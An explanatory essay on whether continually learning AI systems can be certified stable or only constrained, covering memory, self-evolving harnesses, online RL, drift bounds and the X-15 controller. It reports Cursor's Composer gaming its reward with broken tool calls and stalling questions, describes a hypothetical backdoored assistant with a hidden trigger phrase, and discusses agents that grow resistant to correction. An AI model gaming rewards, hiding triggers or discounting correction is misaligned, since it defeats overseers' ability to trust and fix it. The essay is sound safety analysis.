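# Can testing show that a continually changing AI system is stable, or can such systems only be constrained?

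## How AI systems change after release

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Before releasing a new model, a developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of behaviour. Outside bodies such as government AI safety institutes sometimes run their own. An evaluation may measure a capability, meaning what the system can do (such as finding and exploiting a software flaw), or a propensity, meaning what it tends to do (such as refusing requests for malware). Methods include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour.

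*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that the developer stops changing the model's weights once training ends, and nothing users type afterwards alters them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of telling a chatbot that it did a good job, which leaves the model unchanged. Customers in July are therefore using the same model that evaluators tested in January, and the test result holds until the developer releases something new, which evaluators can then test.

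A frozen system carries nothing over from its interactions, so the same input gives the same probability distribution over outputs for every user at any time. (Individual answers still vary, because the model samples them at random.) *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) argues that current evaluation practice depends on this sameness. The paper acknowledges that developers also test fine-tuned variants, which are copies with some further training, and variants without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. But those tests cover changes that somebody makes deliberately, not changes that happen because people use the system.

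The Oxford Martin essay describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Evaluators test CodeBot before release and report that it refuses to generate malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. A software company starts using it in January. How far those findings still apply in July depends on what CodeBot has retained since January.

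### The state of a system

Pacchiardi and colleagues write the condition of a system at a given moment as an internal state, *z*. The state takes in earlier messages, stored memories, the weights and any other settings inside the system that bear on its next output. When an input arrives, the system draws its output from a distribution that depends on both:

output ~ p(output | *z*, input)

After the exchange, an update rule produces the next state from the old one, the input, the output and whatever feedback came back from the user or the environment:

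new *z* = update(*z*, input, output, feedback)

In a frozen system, the update rule does nothing, so *z* keeps its release value and the output depends only on the input. In any other system, *z* can be different when a question asked on Monday is asked again on Tuesday.

A version is the full state of a system at one moment: its weights, stored memory, instructions, tools and permissions. An update is any change from one version to the next, whether it comes from the developer or from the system's own learning. Drift is the difference that gradually builds up between the version in use and the version evaluators tested.

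The inputs also depend on earlier outputs. If CodeBot suggests a database and the company adopts it, the next fifty questions may be about that database. An agent, meaning a system that takes actions with tools as well as answering questions, also picks some of its own inputs, such as when it chooses which file to open. Two copies of CodeBot that start out identical can therefore become very different, because a small early difference changes what each later learns from.

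### Learning within a session and from a store

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe three levels of continual learning (learning from experience during use) above the frozen system. The levels differ in where the system keeps what it learns: in the current session, in a lasting store, or in its parameters.

Frozen systems are still common. A model such as GPT-4 is frozen in this sense when it answers each query with no history of earlier ones. A frozen CodeBot is the same system in July as it was in January. It repeats a mistake on the company's code even after a developer has corrected it a hundred times, and the evaluators' findings remain as valid as when they were made.

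In-context learning happens within one session. Before producing each output, the model reads the conversation so far, up to the limit of its context window, so a correction at ten o'clock affects what it does at eleven. When the session ends, that information is gone. ChatGPT works this way within a conversation, and according to Anthropic's documentation, every session of its coding agent, Claude Code, begins with a fresh context window. CodeBot therefore goes through several hundred working sessions between January and July, each starting from the tested version and moving away from it for a few hours. The test describes the first minute of each session well but the fifth hour less well, and Pacchiardi and colleagues note that long sessions already reduce accuracy and weaken refusals.

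Storage-based learning lasts longer. The weights stay fixed, but the system writes information to an external store and reads it back in later sessions. One example is Claude Code's auto memory, which Anthropic turns on by default in sessions on a user's own machine. The agent writes itself plain-text notes about the user's role and preferences, the user's corrections, ongoing work, and where to find outside information. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index file, whichever comes first, enter the context at the start of every conversation. Each project on each machine has its own directory of notes, which stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. Claude Code can therefore behave differently on a developer's laptop than on the same developer's desktop.

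Other products go beyond note-taking. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduces a scheduled process called dreaming, which reviews past sessions, extracts patterns such as recurring mistakes or preferences shared by a team, and uses them to reorganise the agents' memory. The customer chooses whether these changes take effect automatically or only after a person reviews them. Noqta (2026) dates the announcement to 6 May 2026 and describes the feature as a research preview. In October, according to *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta*, the coding company Cursor released a beta workspace that keeps context over months of work, delegates tasks to other agents and carries out recurring jobs without a new request each time.

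With a store of this kind, by July CodeBot might hold a note that the lead developer is a security professional and another that she approved of the exploit code it wrote for her in April. Both notes are accurate and useful, and both appear before every new request. The evaluators who reported that CodeBot gives limited help with exploits tested it without these notes.

The Oxford Martin essay reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to the weights, so it would exclude all of this. Its reason is that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is a good reason to worry more about weights once something has gone wrong. It matters less for deciding whether the system in use is the same as the one tested, because the output distribution depends on all of *z*, and changing the memory changes *z*.

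### Agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools

Besides facts, a store can hold instructions, procedures and working programs, and an agent that edits these changes how it operates. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) study this process, which they call harness self-evolution. The harness is all the software around a model: its prompts, memory, tools, scheduling, permissions and the loop that controls when it acts and stops. In each round, the agent runs a batch of tasks with its current harness, an assessor scores the results, the system proposes a revision, and an admission step accepts or rejects it. Later runs load the accepted revisions. Their definition includes learning a reusable procedure but excludes adding entries to a log under fixed rules.

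Changes to a model's harness and skills can have a large effect on its capability. Wei and colleagues collect results on SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, scored about 30% with its initial harness and about 78% with the same weights but a revised harness and a learned skill (a stored procedure for a type of task). The larger GPT-5.5 reached 76% when only its skills had improved. Wei and colleagues warn that the comparison between the two models doesn't hold cost equal, but the small model's gain is still a problem for anyone who tests a bare model and reports the score as a property of its weights.

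Letting agents do this can save money. In a simulated office workload that Wei and colleagues also describe, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote itself tools for looking up and summarising spreadsheet data. Building them increased token use (tokens are the units of text a model processes) by roughly 16% on the first task, but by the fifth task the cumulative saving had passed 110,000 tokens. These figures are approximate because they come from separate reports that disagree on exactly how many tokens the first task used.

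How common this is depends on what the agent edits. Agents that write their own memory are in everyday use, and so are skills, though people write many of those. Claude Code will also check a user's instruction files for outdated or contradictory rules and propose edits, which take effect only if the user asks for them. Agents that rewrite their own control code are mostly a research subject, though some early plugins exist. Pacchiardi and colleagues group changes to an agent's architecture with changes to its weights, and I think it will be hard in practice to distinguish a stored procedure from a new piece of architecture. For example, if CodeBot has written a script by July that deploys the company's code to its servers, it has a tool that it lacked when the evaluators tested it.

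### Learning that changes the weights

Parameter-based learning alters the weights themselves in response to use. It is much rarer than memory, but it has left the laboratory. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handled over 400 million requests a day when Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how the company trains it on users' reactions. RL, or reinforcement learning, adjusts a model so that actions with high reward become more likely. In a simplified form of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward of showing a suggestion is

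0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The method needs data from the current model, so Cursor kept releasing new weights and collecting reactions to them, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, runs the result through its test suites and releases it if there are no significant regressions. Composer learned some unwanted behaviors. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to issue broken calls when a task was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative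 reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

At that pace, CodeBot could go through about 870 sets of weights between January and July, and the evaluators' report would describe only the first. All customers would share the same sequence of versions, because Cursor updates one central model. When a system learns separately for each user, as with Claude Code's notes, each user has their own sequence. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test after every such update, so they propose forecasting how a system's behaviour will change.

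Composer is a borderline case of learning in use. Its updates come from live experience and arrive several times a day, but the developer trains and tests each set of weights before release, so the weights are fixed between releases. This arrangement may have changed since March. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported that SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and that the product became Grok Build on 30 November.

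Like Cursor, the start-up Trajectory sells this kind of adaptation. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that Trajectory had opened a platform where customers connect an openly available model to their workplace software, gather feedback on the model's work and have the platform retrain the model automatically. Trajectory's customers include the legal AI company Harvey and the chip maker Nvidia. The founders say that people keep control of the training process.

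A column in Mint in October 2026 still described the weights of general-purpose assistants from the large laboratories as static after release, and expected the laboratories to ship continually learning models in time. Cursor was already an exception if that description is applied to all AI models. On 27 October Google Research published a method, which has not shipped in a product, in which a model stops taking input at scheduled times and moves what it picked up during use into its weights. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the method puts new knowledge into previously dormant parts of the network instead of overwriting old knowledge, and in a test on a series of unfamiliar languages the model forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones.

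In a preprint of 16 November, a model edited its own weights directly, without a training run. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that, in the best result, the model's score on mathematics problems it had not seen rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The three smaller models in the study either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Nobody had independently replicated the work by late November.

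### Change that does not come from learning

An ordinary release can also make a test result out of date, even if the system doesn't learn from its use. When a developer trains a successor to CodeBot and ships it under a new name, or a customer fine-tunes a copy, the version changes once, by someone's decision, so there is a natural time to test it. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude such one-off changes from continual learning for that reason. Jain put the normal interval between named releases at a few months.

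The world can also change around a system that stays the same. If CodeBot's training ended in January, it has no information about a software library that came out in March. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* (2026) reports that the researchers Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik complain that models need teams of engineers to retrain them when conditions change. Such changes can also make a safety finding false. Suppose that in May someone discovers a serious flaw in an encryption library that CodeBot routinely recommends. CodeBot's answers in June come from the same distribution as its answers in January, but the finding that it writes secure code by default is no longer true. Freezing the system does not prevent this, whereas a version that had learned from the security notices in May might still write secure code by default.

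## What it means for a changing system to be stable

When the frozen CodeBot kept recommending a flawed encryption library, its answers were stable but the security of its code was not. Stability means that a stated property persists through updates, so calling a system "stable" has no definite meaning until someone names the property. The literature contains at least five candidates: the outputs stay the same, the system keeps its old skills, its distance from the tested version stays within a limit, its state never leaves a safe region, or people can still correct it.

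### Unchanged outputs

In the strictest sense, a changing system is stable if its current version has the same output distribution as the tested version for every possible input. A frozen system meets this condition automatically, but a learning system meets it only if its updates never change its behavior, which would make the learning useless.

A looser version allows small differences on a chosen list of inputs. An evaluator could give CodeBot January's 500 test prompts again in July and count how many answers had changed. If 20 had, it would matter a lot which 20. Even if none had, the test would only show that CodeBot answers as it used to, which was also true of the CodeBot with the flawed library.

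### Retained skill and the stability gap

Researchers in continual learning usually mean something less strict by "stable". In the Alan Turing Institute's *Continual Learning Stability Testing*, the question is whether a model keeps up its performance on earlier tasks while it learns new ones. These researchers worry about catastrophic forgetting, a sharp fall in performance on old tasks after training on new ones. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes this as a persistent problem when developers fine-tune language models on one task after another.

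Old and new skills share the same weights, so protecting the old ones tends to interfere with learning new ones. This is the stability-plasticity trade-off, where plasticity means the ability to learn. Freezing a system, for example, preserves all its skills but prevents it from learning. According to *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026), researchers usually place a method between a lower reference point, sequential training with no protection, and an upper one, training on all the data at once, which they take to be the best achievable result.

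De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, found that the usual measurements miss much of the forgetting. Researchers had normally tested a network only when it finished each task, but De Lange and colleagues tested after every training step. In one experiment, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits, two at a time, with roughly 500 training steps per pair. The network used experience replay, a common protection against forgetting that stores some old examples and mixes them into later training. For each earlier pair, the researchers recorded the network's lowest accuracy after it had learned that pair, then averaged these minimums. The average was 91.3% when they tested every 100 or every 1,000 steps, but 73.0% when they tested every step.

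Accuracy on the old digits fell sharply just after a new pair arrived and then largely recovered, a dip that De Lange and colleagues call the stability gap. The dip was worse on harder material. When the network learned 100 kinds of object in 20 groups, it finished with an average accuracy of 32.9% across all groups, but the average low point for the earlier groups was 0.5%, no better than guessing. The dip also grew when the new task was less like the old one. In a test with rotated digits, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, while the average low point fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

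De Lange and colleagues explain the dip by dividing each training step into a push to learn the new task and a push to preserve the old ones. When a new task begins, the network already does well on its stored examples from old tasks, so there is almost no error to correct and the second push is close to zero. The first few steps are therefore driven almost entirely by the new task, and they damage the old skills. The stored examples produce errors only after this damage, and the network then relearns what it lost. The dip remained even when the network stored every example it had ever seen.

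The same thing happens in reinforcement learning. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on two simple balancing problems. Each problem came as three tasks that presented the same information in different coordinates, and the agents kept full access to earlier tasks while learning later ones. Averaged over 50 runs each, all four algorithms showed a sharp drop in performance after at least one change of task. For two of the algorithms, performance on the first task dropped during training but held up at all the weights tested on a straight line between those the agent had before a new task and those it had after. Training can therefore cause a temporary drop even when the agent performs well before and after, and a path between the two without a drop exists. Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic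 gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, made the drops smaller on several image benchmarks by changing the training method.

Whether the gap affects users depends on when they use the system. Cursor's customers never use weights from the bottom of a dip, because they get Composer only between rounds of training. A system that answered requests while its weights were changing could expose users to the dips, and De Lange and colleagues warn that someone who controlled its data could cause one on purpose. However, these experiments used small networks and abrupt changes of task, and a mixed stream of coding requests may produce gentler dips.

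Retaining skills is also different from staying safe. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can forget a capability without violating any safety constraint. If CodeBot forgot how to exploit software flaws, it would do worse on a retention test but probably be safer.

### Bounded drift

One can also measure how far the whole system has changed from the tested version, regardless of particular skills. This distance could be the total change in the weights, the number of notes added to memory, or the difference between the two versions' output distributions on a set of prompts. Drift is bounded if the distance never exceeds a fixed limit, however many updates take place.

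Suppose each update first shrinks the distance to 0.9 of its value and then adds at most 1 unit:

new distance ≤ 0.9 × old distance + 1

Starting from zero, the distance can be at most 1 after one update, 1.9 after two and about 6.5 after ten. It never exceeds 10, because at 10 the shrinking removes as much as an update can add. CodeBot would behave roughly like this if it had no notes when evaluators tested it, and then deleted a tenth of its notes and wrote one new one every night. If it never deleted any, it could have 365 notes after 365 nights.

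This pull towards a reference state is an example of contraction. An update rule is a contraction if it multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor below 1. Two copies of CodeBot with different notes would become more alike if they then had the same experiences, and the effect of an odd week in March would shrink by July. Raising the factor from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the limit from 10 to 100. With a factor of 1.01, each update stretches the distance slightly, and after 365 updates it can reach about 3,700. Some systems amplify small differences in this way, which matters for forecasting their behaviour during use.

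A limit on the size of each update is therefore not enough to keep a system stable, because even in the case that reached 365, each update added at most 1 unit. Something has to keep pulling the system back, such as a rule that deletes old notes or regular retraining on the original data.

Bounding a system's drift also doesn't determine how it behaves within the bound. A CodeBot with only ten notes can still have a note that the lead developer approved of exploit code.

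### Staying inside a safe set

Safety requirements usually rule out particular outcomes, so an evaluator can define a set of acceptable states and check whether it is invariant. A set is invariant if every permitted update from a state in the set leads to a state in the set. A system that starts in an invariant set stays there, so the evaluator does not need to predict where in the set it will be. In the example above, the distances from 0 to 10 form an invariant set, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10.

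Checking every possible sequence of updates would be hopeless. In the 1890s, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed a method that avoids this, which is to find a quantity and prove that no permitted step can increase it. The energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with some friction is such a quantity. The marble's path may be complicated, but if it starts without enough energy to reach the rim, it can't escape. In the same way, all states below a given level of the chosen quantity form an invariant set.

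How hard it is to prove that a system will stay in its safe states depends on the property that defines them. If the safe states are those in which CodeBot has no password for the company's production servers, and nothing CodeBot does can give it one, the set is invariant however CodeBot's weights and notes change. If the safe states are instead those in which CodeBot refuses to write malware, membership depends on its response to every possible request. Nobody knows how to determine those responses from billions of weights, let alone find a quantity that could be used to prove that learning preserves the refusals.

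A proof of this kind also depends on an accurate description of the system and the permitted updates. If CodeBot writes five notes one night instead of one, the limit of 10 no longer holds.

### What adaptive flight control learned about proofs

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft long before anyone faced it in language models. A flight controller's gain sets how far the controller moves the control surfaces in response to a given error. The best gain depends on speed and air density, which both varied widely for the X-15, a rocket plane that flew above 350,000 feet. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a controller that set its own gain. It raised the gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, and lowered it when the oscillation grew too large.

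The controller flew 65 times from December 1961, and it performed better than the fixed-gain systems in the other X-15s on flights out of the atmosphere. In a simulator, it gave acceptable handling even after engineers altered the aircraft so much that a pilot could not have flown it unaided. But it didn't reliably hold the gain where its designers intended. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Large commands had saturated the electronics, which hid the oscillation the controller used as a warning sign, so the controller raised the gain when it should have lowered it.

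The pilot, Michael Adams, died on the last of the 65 flights, on 15 November 1967. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) describes the accident. An electrical disturbance during the climb slightly degraded control, and the aircraft's heading began to drift. At its peak of 266,000 feet, the aircraft was pointing 15 degrees to the right, and on the way down it went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was then in an upside-down dive. The adaptive controller began a sustained oscillation that prevented recovery from the dive, and the aircraft broke apart at about 65,000 feet.

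The controller was only one of several causes. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the electrical fault to an onboard experiment and says the control system contributed to the accident. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) attributes the loss to a combination of electrical, control and instrument failures, partly through their effect on the pilot's decisions. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the investigators also thought vertigo had played a part.

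Control theorists spent the following decade looking for adaptive controllers they could prove stable, and by about 1980 they had found some. The proofs showed that every signal in the system would stay bounded, given certain assumptions about the machine being controlled. The designer had to know an upper limit on the number of variables needed to describe the machine, how directly its output followed its input, and whether a positive input eventually pushed the output up or down. The machine also couldn't have hidden internal motions that grew while its output looked steady.

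In 1985 Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed that a small omission from the designer's model could break these guarantees. The model in their example has a response time of about one second. The real machine also has a much faster component, with a response time of about a fifteenth of a second, which an engineer would normally leave out of the model. At around 2.6 cycles per second, the combined delay reaches half a cycle, so each correction pushes the wrong way. In simulation, a small persistent disturbance at that frequency made the controller's gains drift until the whole system became unstable. The theorems were still correct, but they didn't apply to a machine with the extra component. A later fix, called leakage, continually pulls the gains back towards preset values, much as nightly deletions pull CodeBot back towards having no notes.

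Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern controller for the X-15 and call it provably correct. The proof uses simplified equations for flight around a series of operating points, known limits on how far the control surfaces can move, and a loss of control effectiveness as the fault. In simulation, the new controller recovered from an 80% loss of effectiveness on one side, and the original controller did not. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with the new controller. That conclusion goes further than the simulation can support, because the simulation did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin, and Dydek and colleagues acknowledge that the model probably became inaccurate soon after the dive began.

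### Staying correctable

In the remaining sense, a system is stable if the people responsible for it can still fix faults they find later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that the safety of self-modifying agents depends on this as well as on present behaviour. They call an agent teachable if, after any permitted sequence of self-modifications, it can still take in new human information and change its decisions accordingly. An agent that still receives updates may not be teachable, because the updates may have little effect.

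The argument starts from the fact that tests and guardrails deal with what an agent does now. A self-modifying agent can also change what it is able to represent, how strongly new evidence affects it, and which changes to itself it accepts. (The full model adds its memory and its reward.) Some changes that improve performance also make correction less effective. Suppose an agent learns from success at its tasks and from human corrections, but gradually gives the corrections less weight. Its work may keep improving, and it could pass every current test, while each correction has less effect and its developers lose the means to repair it.

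A correction can also work too narrowly. If CodeBot treats every complaint from the security team as an exception for one piece of code, it will comply with each complaint but learn nothing general from them. Wang and colleagues expect this when a learner is very flexible compared with the amount of feedback it gets, because it can memorise a few corrections without changing its wider behaviour. They suggest testing for this by applying a fixed batch of corrections and measuring how much the system changes, including on cases outside the batch.

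There is little experimental support so far. Wang and colleagues compared a small classifier that stopped training at a set budget with one that continued past it. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The same batch of corrections then improved the first classifier by 0.0050 and the second by 0.0044, a difference far smaller than the reported spreads of 0.0039 and 0.0033. Neither classifier edited its own learning process. Wang and colleagues describe the study as a toy illustration, and it shouldn't be given much more weight than that.

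I think Wang and colleagues are right that restrictions on what the agent can do are necessary but not enough on their own. A restriction blocks only the actions that somebody thought to block, and it doesn't help the agent adapt when the rules change.

A more serious objection is that correctability is as hard to certify as behaviour. If CodeBot responds well to a batch of corrections in July, an update in August could change how it responds. The definition covers every permitted sequence of self-modifications, which is far more than anyone could test. Wang and colleagues propose to reject any self-modification that lowers correctability below a set minimum. They recognise that this is useless if the agent can edit the rule, so they want something outside the agent's control to enforce it. But then the lasting guarantee comes from a constraint, and the guarantee is only as good as the test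 that the constraint applies. Correctability may still be well worth protecting, but it doesn't avoid the problem of testing a system that changes.

It also matters who corrects the system. A CodeBot that readily accepts new instructions from its owner may accept them as readily from an attacker who has taken over the owner's account.

### Two hard cases

Suppose that by July CodeBot has learned the company's whole codebase, replaced most of its tools and forgotten a programming language that nobody there uses. It has never broken a security rule, and its updates cannot lead to a state in which it would. Its outputs have changed and it is now very different from the version that evaluators tested, but it has stayed inside the safe set. Gong and colleagues make the general point that persistent change is not necessarily unsafe. An operator who shut CodeBot down because it had drifted too far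 would be shutting down a safe system, although we can't tell from this description whether it is still correctable.

Now imagine a CodeBot that never changes, but inserts a security flaw whenever a request contains a certain rare phrase. It has kept all its skills, its distance from the tested version is zero, and its outputs are unchanged in the strict sense, because the January version would have responded to the phrase in the same way. It was never in the safe set, but evaluators who didn't try the phrase would have put it there. Correction might also fail, because hidden behaviours of this kind survived later safety training in research cited by Gong and colleagues.

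The X-15's controller resembled this second CodeBot. Its design had a weakness under large commands from the start, but the weakness became fatal only through a rare combination of events. Comparing each new version with the old one would not reveal a fault that both share. To find it, evaluators would have to encounter the trigger or look inside the system for the mechanism that responds to it.

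## The argument that systems can be constrained but not certified

Evaluators can keep searching a frozen CodeBot for hidden triggers after its release. But if CodeBot keeps learning, customers in July are using a version that nobody has searched. The argument that people can constrain systems that keep learning, but never certify them, starts from this problem. The argument's strength depends a lot on what "certify" means.

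### Three meanings of "certify"

A certificate is a claim, backed by proof or by evidence of various kinds, that a system has a stated property over a stated period and range of conditions.

A mathematical guarantee is a proof that the property holds in every case the proof covers, such as the proof that CodeBot's distance from the tested version never exceeds 10. That limit holds over any sequence of nights, provided every update follows the stated rule. Such a proof has no error rate, but it fails if the description of the system is wrong, as it was for the adaptive controllers that Rohrs and his colleagues studied.

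A statistical claim allows for a stated amount of error. Suppose evaluators draw 3,000 requests at random from those CodeBot will receive, and it mishandles none of them. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, as long as neither CodeBot nor the mix of requests changes.

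*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) derives a statistical certificate for a filter that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the developer wants an unsafe action to get past the filter in at most 1% of tasks. The developer uses known violations to set the filter so that it misses at most 1% ÷ 20, or 0.05%, of violations at each step. The certificate holds for a limited sample and any data distribution, but it requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the cases used to set the filter must be statistically interchangeable with those it handles later. An agent that learns new ways of acting can break that condition.

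An official approval is an authority's decision to let a company sell or operate something. The authority may require proofs, statistics or neither. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which does not change after certification, with AI systems, which keep changing through retraining and new tools. Brecker, Ardagna and colleagues likewise argue that existing certifications are unsuitable for systems that learn.

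The argument must be that nobody could give an authority good enough evidence to certify a learning system. The claim that nobody can certify one in the official sense is false, because an authority can approve anything it likes.

### Certifying a version, a procedure or a limit

The January report on CodeBot covers one version. A certificate could instead cover the procedure that produces versions. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves after release, takes the view that certifying such a robot means certifying a process that can produce new behaviours, and that each update needs approval.

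*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a coding agent built on this principle. The underlying model stays frozen, and the agent may modify only its harness and a small add-on. Each modification must pass a statistical test before it takes effect. The tests share a fixed error budget, so the risk of wrongly admitting a change does not keep growing as the agent proposes more.

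Developers can also limit what any version of the system is able to do, without changing the system or how it learns. A constraint is a limit on what a system can do or how far it can change, enforced by something other than the system's own dispositions. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), for example, an evolving agent can gain authority as it works, but never beyond a limit set when the user first granted it access.

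Constraining a system still requires certifying the constraint. If CodeBot's safety depends on its having no route to the company's production servers, someone has to establish that no route exists. This is usually easier than certifying CodeBot, because the network is simpler and does not learn.

### The five premises

The argument can be set out like this:

1. A test describes the version tested.
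2. The version in use soon differs from it, in ways set by experience that the tester cannot foresee.
3. No test of the earlier version bounds the behaviour of the later one.
4. Testing or watching every later version cannot keep pace with the changes.
5. A limit enforced from outside holds whatever the system becomes.

Hence assurance about a continually changing system must rest on constraints.

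This is a reconstruction. Researchers have defended several of the premises separately, but no known source states all five together with the conclusion.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if all five premises are true. The first four are about testing and watching, and a proof about how a system learns is neither. The proof that nightly deletion keeps CodeBot's notes within a limit covers every later version without anyone testing any of them. The argument therefore also needs the claim that nobody can prove anything useful about the learning process. That is plausible if the property is refusing to write malware, but false if it is the number of notes. (A defender could reply that the nightly deletion is itself a constraint, if something other than CodeBot carries it out.)

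Without premise 5, the same reasoning would support a gloomier conclusion: that there can be no lasting assurance unless the system stops learning.

### Who holds which part

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, comes closest to making the full argument that changing systems can be constrained but not certified. The preprint presents a proof that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next self-modification. If the proof is correct, an algorithm could give lasting certification only to systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

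Gumbau Mezquita also gives a reason for premise 4. Checking a new version takes time, and a system that doesn't wait for the result acts in the meantime as an unchecked version. Having a second AI do the checking does not help if that AI also changes, because someone then has to check it too.

These results are stronger against mathematical guarantees than against statistical claims. Gumbau Mezquita shows that a system could pass every test at every stage and still fail just outside the tested range, but acknowledges that such a failure is not necessarily likely to happen by accident. Gumbau Mezquita also does not assert premise 5. The preprint describes shields, isolation and similar measures as each sacrificing some generality, speed or exactness, and concludes that they do not resolve the tension between safety and generality.

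More writers accept the weaker claim that test results go out of date. In its essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that evaluations expire, and that an evaluator who tests a learning system has "certified a snapshot". In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Lin, Deng and colleagues call this the temporal invalidation of safety certification, meaning that a guarantee verified at one time covers only the system's state at that time. On premise 3, *Hair-Trigger Alignment* reports a proof that black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs, cannot guarantee that a model will stay aligned after an update.

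In the slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan argues that much of today's evaluation and alignment practice was built for static models. Developers test a model before release and publish the findings in a model card, but those findings may not hold once the model changes. With current methods, it would cost too much to continually repeat the tests or the reinforcement learning used to make models behave well. The Oxford Martin essay adds that a system that learns from being tested may learn to pass tests rather than to be safe.

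These writers do not all propose constraints. The Oxford Martin essay suggests limiting drift and separating the parts of a system that learn from the parts responsible for its safety behaviour, but it also suggests continuous certification. Lin and colleagues want verification to continue while the system runs. Their claim covers only systems that control their own updates, not software whose updates need outside approval. It probably doesn't cover Cursor's Composer, because the company tests and releases each set of weights. Chan thinks the right solution to continual learning might avoid the problem altogether.

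*Non-termination*, a forum essay, directly contradicts premise 5. It argues that safeguards decay as a system adapts around them, while human approval becomes a formality and political pressure moves the legal boundaries. The essay offers no evidence for this, but it does identify a weakness in the premise, which is that the people who enforce a limit from outside can relax it even if the system never gets past it.

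### Which version did the test describe?

Premise 1 is less trivial than it sounds, because when a system runs on a company's own servers, it is often hard to say which version a test covered. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, compare such systems with ordinary software. A report of a security flaw names the affected versions of a program, and anyone can check a copy against a hash, a short code computed from the program's contents. The public name of a hosted AI model only directs a request to a service. The company can change the weights, instructions, safety filters or serving software behind that name without telling anyone.

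A statement such as "this model refuses requests for malware" implies both that some configuration refused when evaluators tested it and that people who use the same name now are reaching that configuration. The second claim can be false even when the first is true. In April 2025 a training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually likely to agree with its users, and OpenAI reversed the update within four days. The model's name didn't change, so researchers who had evaluated it a few days earlier could not tell from the name whether their findings still applied.

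OpenAI partly addresses this with a code in the response data that is supposed to identify the configuration behind an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 observations of six model names over two months and found that none of the names was stable enough to serve as a reference, even those tied to a dated snapshot. A change in the code shows that something in the service changed, but not necessarily the answers. Even so, the findings weaken the assumption that customers in July are using January's model, for reasons unrelated to learning.

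Better records can fix much of this. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses a structured argument that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims of its own. One of its criticisms is that results for one version do not carry over to later versions without configuration management, the practice of tracking exactly which version is which.

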